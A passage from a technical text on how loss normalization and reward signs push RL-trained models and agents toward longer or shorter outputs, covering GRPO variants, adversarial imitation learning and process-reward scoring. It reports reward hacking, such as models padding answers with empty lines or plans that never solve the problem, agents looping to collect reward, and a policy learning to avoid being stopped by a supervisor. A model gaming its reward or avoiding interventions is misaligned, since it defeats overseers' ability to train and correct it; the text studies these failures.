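### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues call their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces $T_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum answer length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers above gets a weight of −0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

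Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers lengthened under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed, which Dr. GRPO prevented. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without losing accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the division by answer length alone.

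The bias in GRPO also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source ones and found that all of them divide the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same fixed length.

Dividing by output length can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length gave the tokens in those outputs larger updates, which pushed the model toward reporting fewer objects.

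### Length mass

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, derive a simple measure of the pressure that a group of answers puts on length. An answer that ends on its own has $T_i - 1$ tokens that continue it and one end-of-sequence token. Raising the probability of a continuing token makes stopping less likely at that point, and raising the probability of the end token makes it more likely. Their "length mass" adds up the advantages of the continuing tokens and subtracts those of the end tokens:

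$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[(T_i - 1)A_i - A_i\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i T_i - 2\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i T_i$$

The last step holds because GRPO's advantages sum to zero. If a share $q$ of the answers is right, the standard deviation of the marks is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Right answers then have an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and wrong ones $-q/\sigma$. There are $Gq$ right answers and $G(1-q)$ wrong ones, which gives

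$$\Phi = G\sigma\,(L_\text{correct} - L_\text{incorrect})$$

where the two $L$ terms are the average lengths of right and wrong answers.

If each line had 20 tokens, the four padded answers from the opening example would be 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens long. The two shorter answers are right and average 150 tokens, while the two longer ones are wrong and average 700. With $G = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, Φ is −1,100, so training favours shorter answers. If the two longer answers had been right instead, Φ would be +1,100. GRPO in this form amplifies whatever link between length and correctness is already present in the samples. Han and colleagues conclude that a model cannot gain from length unless its longer answers are right more often.

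Their formula assumes that every token in the group has the same divisor. It therefore doesn't describe the original GRPO, which divides by each answer's own length. Counting in the same way with weights of $A_i/T_i$ gives

$$\Phi_\text{div} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

so the average of $1/T$ takes the place of average length. The table compares the two measures for groups with two right and two wrong answers. Only the signs are comparable, since the scales differ.

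| Lengths of right answers | Lengths of wrong answers | Φ with a shared divisor | Φ with division by answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200 | 400, 1,000 | −1,100 | −0.023 |
| 400, 1,000 | 100, 200 | +1,100 | +0.023 |
| 500, 500 | 50, 1,500 | −550 | +0.033 |
| 50, 1,500 | 500, 500 | +550 | −0.033 |

In the third row, the two rules have opposite effects on length. With a shared divisor, the 1,500-token wrong answer dominates the update and training favours shorter outputs. Dividing by each answer's own length gives each token of the 50-token wrong answer a weight of −0.02 and each token of the 1,500-token one about −0.0007. The update mainly discourages giving up early, so length grows. Division can therefore lengthen answers even when the wrong ones are longer on average, if some of them are very short.

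The same sum $\sum A_i/T_i$ is the net weight on any opening words that all the answers share. This weight is zero when every advantage has the same divisor, but dividing each advantage by its own answer's length makes it −0.017 in the third row, so training makes the shared opening less likely even though half the answers are right. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this distortion as a general result of unequal weighting.

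Length mass is a large simplification. It counts every continuing token equally, but a model has almost no chance of stopping mid-sentence, so lowering one token's probability there mostly raises the probability of other continuing tokens. It also leaves out clipping and the fact that different decisions share parameters. Finally, it treats every answer as reaching an end token. Truncated answers don't, but under GRPO they nearly always count as wrong, which works against further growth in length.

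The sign of Φ also depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Fatemi and colleagues report that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens in its right answers and 11,519 in its wrong ones. Some of that gap may exist because hard problems lead to answers that are both long and wrong, so the gap does not show which way training would push length on any single problem.

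### Rewarding the correct part of a wrong answer

CLIFF itself, the method of Han and colleagues, departs from this neutral case. A teacher model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the tokens before that mistake get a chosen fraction $f$ of a right answer's advantage. The tokens from the mistake onward get the usual negative advantage. The trainer then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group. Under these rules, the length mass favours longer answers whenever

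$$\frac{L_\text{correct}}{L_\text{incorrect}} > 1 - s\left(1 + f\,\frac{1-q}{q}\right)$$

where $s$ is the average share of a wrong answer that comes before its first mistake. Under GRPO with a shared divisor, right answers have to be longer than wrong ones before training favours length, so the threshold is 1. If half the answers are right and mistakes come halfway through, the threshold falls to 0.5 for $f = 0$. For $f = 1$ it falls to 0, which any pair of lengths exceeds. A model can then benefit from adding harmless lines before the difficult step, much as it does when a scorer pays for every line.

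Han and colleagues tested three values of $f$ on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | Average length | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,279 | 61.7% |
| CLIFF, $f = 0$ | 1,506 | 65.7% |
| CLIFF, $f = 0.5$ | 1,481 | 64.7% |
| CLIFF, $f = 1$ | 1,959 | 64.0% |

Raising $f$ from 0 to 1 caused length drift, making answers 30% longer and slightly less accurate. The formula predicts that pressure toward longer answers grows steadily with $f$, but $f = 0.5$ did not lengthen them. The extra length at $f = 0$ came with higher accuracy than GRPO, so at least some of it may have been useful. CLIFF treats truncated answers as wrong from the first token because the teacher might otherwise approve a long opening that never reached a conclusion.

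### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this token aggregation and puts Dr. GRPO in the same class because its divisor doesn't depend on the answer's length either. The paper calls GRPO's original rule sequence aggregation.

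They show that token aggregation ties the strength of the positive and negative updates to length. If $\delta_\text{correct}$ and $\delta_\text{incorrect}$ are the average token terms in right and wrong answers, then

$$J_\text{token} \propto L_\text{correct}\,\delta_\text{correct} - L_\text{incorrect}\,\delta_\text{incorrect}$$

In the first group of the length table, right answers had an average length of 150 and wrong answers 700, so wrong answers have 4.7 times the weight of right ones. Under sequence aggregation, the two have equal weight. Huang and colleagues call the imbalance a bias, meaning a departure from equal weight. The plain policy gradient produces the same imbalance, and Liu and colleagues, who use "bias" to mean a departure from that gradient, removed the division by length to recover it.

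The imbalance can cause practical problems. *EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent for visual tasks, notes that a few extremely long answers can dominate an update. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measured the net credit that training gave to an agent's tool calls. Weighting by length turned this credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Training then discourages tool use in general, including calls that worked but were part of a long failed attempt.

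Huang and colleagues compared sequence and token aggregation on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, sequence aggregation gave higher final accuracy on both sets (44.8% against 43.6%, and 46.1% against 43.5%). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token aggregation had the higher peak accuracy on both sets, but by the end of training each rule led on one set. They attribute the difference between the models to the lengths of their answers. The larger model's answers varied more in length, while the smaller model had a wider gap in length between right and wrong answers.

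Their own rule averages over tokens separately within the right and wrong answers, then combines the two averages according to the number of answers in each group. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, mostly by small margins. These results cover accuracy and stability, so they don't show which rule causes more length drift.

### Conflicting advice on which average to use

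Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames verbosity on averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each answer, but Liu and colleagues blame the division by answer length that this involves.

Verma describes a penalty that is smaller per token when a wrong answer is long, so the mechanism concerns negative advantages. The next table shows where such a penalty arises, using the two wrong answers from the start of this section in a group with 2,000 tokens in total.

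| Rule | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer | Total weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 and −1 |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 and −0.5 |
| Constant divisor of 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 and −1 |

The penalty per token is smaller in the longer answer only when averaging is done within each answer. Averaging over all tokens gives the long wrong answer ten times the total penalty of the short one. Verma's explanation therefore fits the rule that the book recommends, not the one it identifies as the cause. An earlier chapter of the book credits Dr. GRPO with fixing the smaller per-token penalty, which agrees with Liu and colleagues.

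Averaging over all tokens can still lengthen answers in other ways. When the right answers in a group are the longer ones, their positive advantages count for more (the case of a positive Φ). Long wrong answers can also increase length, as *QLPO* (2026) argues for GFPO, which trains only on the shortest answers in each group. If wrong answers contribute most of the tokens in that selection, the update mainly lowers the probability of the selected answers, and the probability moves to the longer answers outside the selection. *QLPO* reports that length grew in this way during training.

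Length mass does not capture this effect because it is based on the assumption that probability taken from a continuing token goes to the end token. If answers grow longer under token averaging, a useful first check is therefore to compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same prompts. Averaging within each answer instead would reduce the influence of long right answers, but it would bring back the weak per-token penalty on long wrong ones.

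### Correct gradients and equal influence

An unbiased policy gradient gives every token the full advantage, so a 1,000-token answer has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one. Giving both answers equal influence requires dividing by length. An update can be unbiased and give answers equal influence only if all answers are equally long. Ding and colleagues proved in 2026 that no weighting based on length achieves both in general. Schwab (2026) writes in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that Ding and colleagues' analysis relies on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent, and that a biased update can still improve the model.

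Schwab works out when dividing by length makes the expected update lower the success rate. In one example, a policy chooses between a wrong answer of 100 steps (probability 10%), a right answer of 1 step (10%) and a right answer of 100 steps (80%). The trainer subtracts the average reward and divides by length, so the one-step answer gets 100 times the weight of either of the others. Its probability rises, but so does the wrong answer's, because the long right answer loses more probability than the short one gains.

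With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the short right answer is more than about 33 times shorter than the others. A difference in average length between right and wrong answers is not enough to cause it, because lengths must also vary within at least one of the two groups. In another of Schwab's simulated tasks, the divided update lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook the undivided one.

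Developers also have a reason to keep the division. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making gradients noisier. For a related loss, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives an upper limit on the size of one answer's gradient. This limit is $T$ times larger without the division, so one very long answer can cause a very large update.

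### When positive and negative updates don't balance

Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the average update unchanged, but Schwab shows that this no longer holds once the trainer divides by length. A baseline that is too high makes advantages too negative on average, and in the stopping model, dividing by length then favours longer answers, while a baseline that is too low favours shorter ones. GRPO limits the problem because its advantages sum to zero in each group, but clipping can upset this balance.

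In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and GSPO to train a model that reads images and text, changing only the loss. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes and clips one probability ratio for each whole answer. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

Their explanation combines clipping with division by answer length. GSPO clips a far larger share of tokens than GRPO does. In common settings the clipping range is also wider for increases in probability than for decreases, so clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates are mostly positive, and dividing by length makes positive updates favour short answers. They consider the effect of division "not very significant" in plain GRPO, where positive and negative updates are closer to balance, which is a milder view than the one behind Dr. GRPO.

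The LUSPO method multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. This stopped answers from getting shorter, and on the 2024 AIME it improved on GSPO's accuracy by up to 2.9% for one text model and 6.9% for another. "Length-unbiased" means that no division distorts the gradient, and long answers have more influence as a result. Under GSPO, answers shrank on one dataset but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems, so the update rule alone does not determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

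PPO can lose the balance in a different way. Its usual advantage estimator takes the final prediction error of PPO's second network, passes it back through the answer and multiplies it by a number λ at each token. With the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the error. Fatemi and colleagues show that if the error at the end is $R$, the loss averaged over an answer of length $T$ is roughly proportional to

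$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $R = -0.5$ and λ = 0.95, this is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. They conclude that PPO favours long answers when rewards are negative and short ones when rewards are positive.

To test this, they trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and gave every attempt a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell. This is weak evidence that the falling loss caused the growth, because the formula contains $1/T$, so the loss would fall whatever made the answers longer. The approximation also leaves out errors in the network's other predictions. If the typical error per token is larger than $|R|/T$, which is 0.00005 for a 10,000-token answer, those errors could outweigh the effect.

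The stopping model gives another reason to expect longer answers. With λ = 0.95, the end token receives the whole negative error, while most of the tokens before it receive almost none. At a mean length of 1,000, the push against continuing offsets only about 2% of the push against stopping, so answers lengthen even without division by length. With λ = 1 and no division, the two pushes cancel.

GRPO does not create this pressure on problems the model never solves, because every answer in the group gets the same reward and every advantage is zero. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, only the penalty for moving away from the original model still affected training, and the shortest answers became much shorter.

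## Experiments in small simulated environments

Researchers have isolated the effect of positive step rewards most cleanly in imitation learning, where an agent learns a task by copying an expert. In this section, a step is one move of the agent. The environments are small, such as a simulated one-legged robot or a grid with a few doors. An experimenter can keep the task and training algorithm fixed, change only the sign of the reward, and see whether the agent still finishes the task.

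### Rewards from a classifier

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert doing the task, without a hand-written reward function. It trains two networks against each other. One is a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs $D$, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The other is the agent's policy, which earns more reward when $D$ is higher for its steps. As the agent improves, the classifier keeps training on its latest behaviour. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016.

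Three formulas for turning $D$ into a reward are common. The table uses natural logarithms.

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Because $D$ is a probability, $\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$ are never above zero, so the first reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never below zero. The third reward is positive when the classifier rates the step as more likely to have come from the expert, and negative when it rates this as less likely.

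All three rewards rise with $D$, so they rank any two steps in the same order, but they differ in whether an additional step increases the total reward. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, the best the classifier can do is output $D = 0.5$, and each additional step earns 0.69, −0.69 or 0, depending on the reward.

### The three-state loop

Kostrikov and colleagues show the consequence in a task with only a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second agent reaches the middle, returns to the start once, and then follows the expert's path to the goal. The classifier gives the move back to the start a reward close to zero because the expert never makes it.

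Let $r_1$ be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and $r_2$ the reward for moving to the goal. The two returns are

$$R_\text{expert} = r_1 + \gamma r_2, \qquad R_\text{loop} = r_1 + 0 + \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_2$$

The expert's route has the higher return only if

$$r_1 < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_2$$

With a discount of 0.99, the first move must earn less than about 2% of what the goal move earns.

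The actual ratio depends on how often each agent makes each move. The first move accounts for half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so a fully trained classifier assigns it $D = 0.5$. The goal move accounts for half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so its value is $D = 2/3$. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the rewards are 0.69 and 1.10, a ratio of about 63%. Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms with the same ratio. The loop has a return of 2.44, and the expert's route has a return of 1.78.

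The classifier detects that the agent is looping more and more, but the reward cannot penalize the move back because it has a floor of zero. However many round trips the agent makes, the first move of each trip still accounts for half of its moves and still receives a reward of 0.69. The reward for the goal move grows to $\ln(n+2)$ after $n$ round trips, but it would have to exceed 34.5 to make finishing the better choice, which takes about $10^{15}$ round trips.

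### When looping beats finishing

That example has a single detour. Jena and colleagues ask what happens if the agent never finishes. Their idealised classifier gives a reward of $R$ for the expert's action in a state and nothing for any other. The agent follows the expert until one step before the end, so everything up to that point is the same. If it finishes, it gets $R$ and the episode is over. If it loops, it alternates between a wrong move that earns nothing and an expert move that earns $R$, which is worth

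$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

Looping is at least as good as finishing when $\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma^2$, which gives the threshold of 0.618 from the theory section. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the expert's path. At a discount factor of 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as the final step.

Jena and colleagues then repeat the calculation for a two-signed reward, which subtracts $R$ for a wrong move. The loop is now worth $-R/(1+\gamma)$, which is negative, so finishing is better at any discount. But if the penalty is only a fraction $k$ of $R$, looping is at least as good as finishing whenever $k \le \gamma^2 + \gamma - 1$. At a discount of 0.99 this threshold is 0.97, so a penalty 3% smaller than the reward is enough to bring back the survival bias.

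### Rewards with no expert behind them

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could score from the bias alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over, and replaced the classifier with one that always outputs 0.5. Every step therefore earned the same positive reward, and the agent had no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. An experimenter who saw only the score could have mistaken this for partial imitation.

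The same reward, $-\log(1-D)$, fails when the task is to finish quickly. In a second pair of tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this with the learned reward for the finished state, introduced in the theory section. They append this state to every recorded episode, including the expert's, and mark it with a flag. The classifier then scores it like any other state. If the expert usually finishes and the agent keeps looping, the classifier associates the finished state with the expert and gives it a high reward, which encourages the agent to end the episode. If the agent ends episodes that the expert would have continued, the finished state gets a low reward. With this change, the arm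 learned both tasks. They also tried adding the finished state's entire future reward at once, $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, but found this much less stable.

### Gridworlds with more than one way to end

Episodes in the earlier tasks end mainly in one way, when the robot falls or when the arm reaches the block. Jena and colleagues wanted tasks that could end in either success or failure, so they trained agents with PPO in five gridworlds, using 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. They ran three random seeds for every combination of task and reward, and tested each trained agent on 20 episodes. The last column shows results for their version of the learned finished-state reward.

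| Task | What ends the episode early | Positive | Negative | Two-signed | Learned finished-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaching the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| GoToDoor | opening any of four doors (only red counts) | 0% | 93% | 97% | 26% |
| RedBlueDoors | opening the blue door (red must come first) | 0% | 83% | 91% | 70% |
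| DistShift | reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 85% | 97% | 76% |

Under the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every task. Three seeds are enough to establish a gap between 0% and more than 80%, but not to rank the negative and two-signed rewards in GoToDoor, which differ by two or three episodes out of 60.

Jena and colleagues also fixed $D$ at 0.5 under the negative reward, so every step received the same penalty. In Empty, termination bias alone was enough for the agent to succeed every time without any information about the expert, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time. In RedBlueDoors, it never succeeded.

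The weak results in the last column illustrate their objection to Kostrikov and colleagues. In the original implementation, the finished state consists only of the flag, so opening the wrong door leads to the same state as opening the right one. The classifier can still give a lower reward for the move that opened the wrong door, but at a discount of 0.99, the reward for the finished state counts 99 times as much as the reward for that single step. Some of the shortfall may also come from Jena and colleagues' version of the method, which they rewrote for a different training algorithm and which learned slowly even in tasks with one ending.

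### Do the biases matter on standard benchmarks?

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test, in which the researchers trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot-control tasks. In five of the tasks, better behaviour makes episodes longer, because an episode ends when the robot falls or drops the pen it is holding. On these five, the positive reward did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers turned on the finished-state remedy. They conclude that without the remedy, the reward's bias had driven much of the learning, and imitation had played a smaller part.

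Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks and suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than others believe. Here are their scores for the three formulas above, where 1 is about the expert's level.

| Task | Positive | Two-signed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
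| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Survival bias explains the pattern better than the paper's conclusion does. The reward formula makes little difference in HalfCheetah and Reacher, which run for a fixed number of steps. In the other four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, and the positive reward performs much better. Staying upright is most of what these tasks require, so an incentive to prolong the episode helps. Showing that the same incentive can do harm requires tasks that end in success, like the gridworlds.

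Wang and Li's results count against the two-signed reward as a general cure. The agents in the table were trained with PPO, but when Wang and Li switched to another training algorithm, the two-signed reward did very well on BipedalWalker, so its success depends on more than its sign.

A positive reward can also be too large. One of the eight formulas, $e^D$, gives between 1 and 2.72 for every step. It failed completely on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d. This is probably the crowding-out described in the theory section, since most of the reward comes from just taking a step.

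### Tests for the bias, and fixed-length evaluation

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a diagnostic task. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a ten-step limit, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in one version, so the best policy is to keep going, and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to leave. An unbiased algorithm should learn from the expert which version it is in.

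Two of three public implementations of GAIL, each run with 15 seeds, matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the reverse. The result of a published comparison with "GAIL" on tasks of variable length could therefore depend on which implementation the researcher used.

An algorithm that learns from human preferences did no better, for a different reason. The tested version learns a reward by comparing pairs of clips of equal length. In this task all such clips are worth the same, so the comparisons carry no information. The reward kept whatever sign it had at random initialisation, so some seeds matched the expert and others did no better than chance. More generally, comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine the average reward per step.

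Based on such results, the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, says researchers should evaluate on episodes of fixed length. In MountainCar, a standard task, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant penalty eventually gets the car there. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balanced pole falls over, so any constant bonus keeps the pole up. An algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward.

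According to the same documentation, the finished-state remedy does not solve this problem, because the rule for ending an episode still reveals information about the task. The remedy only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally. By default, the library does not allow GAIL and similar methods to train on variable-length tasks. A companion project, seals, offers versions of common benchmarks in which episode endings do not reveal this information.

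Before the library existed, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed all variable-length episodes in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* so that human feedback would be the agent's only guide to the task. In the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ended an episode after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game so that the agent experienced one continuous episode.

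### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat the bias as a known hazard, but they don't all deal with it in the same way. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose and recombine reward formulas, and kept those that brought agents closest to the expert. After 200 candidates, the winner was

$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x) \cdot (\tanh(x) + 1)$$

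where $x = \log D - \log(1-D)$. It lies between 0 and 1, so it is never negative.

Chirra and colleagues ran the search on a simplified version of Space Invaders, where episode length varies. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the robot tasks but not for the games, because fixing the length of the games made performance much worse. Rewards that were always negative, or that could take either sign, did poorly on the games, and they attributed this to agents ending episodes early. When agents can do this, a search will tend to favour positive reward formulas whether or not they help with imitation.

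Survival bias cannot explain the whole result, because the new formula also beat GAIL's positive reward, by 12.5% in the game used for the search. The two differ most on bad steps. At $x = -2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random play, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.127 and the new one gives 0.002. A reward can therefore be positive yet give an agent little benefit from prolonging an episode with bad steps.

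*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that ending an episode can affect how an agent behaves even when the ending carries no reward. An expert supervises a policy and can stop an episode in an emergency. Although the reward for interventions was always zero, the policy learned to avoid being stopped above all else, because a stopped episode forfeits the reward it would otherwise have collected. Its success rate on the task collapsed. The paper's fix is to treat an intervention like a time limit used only for convenience and apply the correction that Pardo and colleagues use for such limits.

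The problem also arises in large robot models. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a system built on pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. They warn that under positive rewards an agent will "stay alive" and never complete the task. Their learned reward is initially positive for expert-like moves, negative for wrong moves in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states. An agent could therefore move into unfamiliar states without penalty and return to collect more positive reward, so looping could be rewarded overall.

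Scherer and colleagues therefore subtract the highest reward found in the expert data and clip the result, so that every step is penalized. This is safe in their simulated tasks because only success ends an episode early. On the hardest insertion task, success rose from 14% to 92%. The whole method produced that gain, so it does not measure how much the reward shift contributed.

### From gridworlds to language models

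Jena and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method that developers also use for language models. The agents learned the loop, as the stopping argument predicts. Small tasks also allow controls that would be hard to run on a language model, such as switching the expert off entirely.

The size and speed of the effect do not carry over to language models, because a gridworld agent starts out close to random, while a pretrained language model already has a strong tendency to end its answers. Experiments on language models are needed to measure how many updates it takes to overcome that tendency and at what length the answers settle.

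Gridworlds and language models also differ in how much of the past the scorer can use. When a gridworld agent steps back, it returns to a state it has already visited, and a reward based only on the current state and action must be the same as before if the agent repeats its action. A language model never returns to an earlier state, so a scorer could in principle give the tenth repetition of a line a lower reward than the first. However, the classifier in these experiments keeps training against the agent, while a process reward model often stays fixed during a run, which leaves any weakness in it exploitable until training ends.

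These remedies only partly carry over to language models. A developer can shift step scores below zero, but a language model can always end its answer, right or wrong, so its situation is closer to GoToDoor than to the robot task, where the episode ends only on success. Fixed-length episodes would remove the bias entirely, but they would also prevent the model from learning when to stop, which it needs to do.

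## Experiments with language models scored step by step

In this section, a step is a line or paragraph of reasoning, or a single critique, that a process reward model or similar scorer rates. A round is one training cycle, in which the model writes a batch of answers and the trainer updates the model.

Gao and colleagues trained a small model with a bonus for right answers, and it improved. When they also rewarded it with the sum of the scores for each line, it filled its answers with empty lines. Adding these scores clearly caused the damage, but the comparison does not show how, because the scores might have been a poor guide to good reasoning however the trainer combined them. A sharper test keeps the scorer fixed and changes only how its scores become a reward.

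### Sum against minimum

Cheng and colleagues ran that test with a scorer trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of solutions as right or wrong. They used the scorer to train three Qwen2.5 models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The models wrote eight answers to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and a blank line marked the end of a step. In some runs the scorer supplied the whole reward. In others, the model also received a reward of 1 for a right final answer on a tenth of the problems.

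Both runs with summed scores collapsed at round 25. Runs that used the lowest step score instead stayed stable for more than 200 rounds.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Summed scores, at round 80 | about 30% |
| Lowest score | 49.3% |
| Right-or-wrong check on every problem | 48.3% |
| Lowest score, plus the check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

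The figures for the stable runs come from the best saved version of each model, which raises them slightly, but that cannot explain a gap of almost 20 points or a fall below the untrained model. The way the scores were combined therefore caused the collapse. The mixed reward's lead in the last row is much less certain, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three stable runs average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

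### How minimum scoring assigns credit

Developers who use a scorer to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its worst step, since one error can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues carried this rule over to training. If step $i$ has score $r_i$ and the worst of the $n$ steps is step $w$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

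Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight and let the code add up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the worst step and the sum approaches the minimum score. The main experiments used $T = 0.1$.

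The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest step score, however long the answer. With an exact minimum, an extra line lowers the total if it scores below the worst step and otherwise doesn't change it. The approximation leaves a small incentive to pad. Adding 100 lines that score 0.8 each to an answer with a single step that scores 0.3 raises the total to 0.50. Plain summation would raise it to 80.3.

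The next table applies both rules to a real answer from Cheng and colleagues' training. The step scores are the differences between the summed returns they report, and the last column uses an exact minimum. Cheng and colleagues leave out the baseline for simplicity.

| Step | Part of the answer | Score | Return with a sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
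| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The answer is wrong. Summation still raises the probability of the three thinking steps and lowers the probability of every solution step, including the two that score well. Taking the minimum lowers the probability of every step up to the worst error.

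### What the summed runs learned

The model trained on the sum of its step scores learned to reason about problems without solving them. In one example, it answers a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each with a heading, that describe which identities to use but never compute a value. Unlike the padded output in Gao and colleagues' run, this answer is a plan of ordinary length, and it contains only the kind of step that the scorer rates highly.

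The table shows why this is only partly a matter of length. The steps after the third total −0.17, while stopping there would have added 0, so summing the rewards favours ending the answer before the risky part begins. This is true even though the nine steps average 0.28, which would predict longer outputs under the simple rule that a positive per-step mean favours length. Summing would also favour a fourth or fifth thinking step if the scorer rated those at 0.9 as well. Both effects follow from the reward still to come, as derived in the theory section, but only the second makes answers longer.

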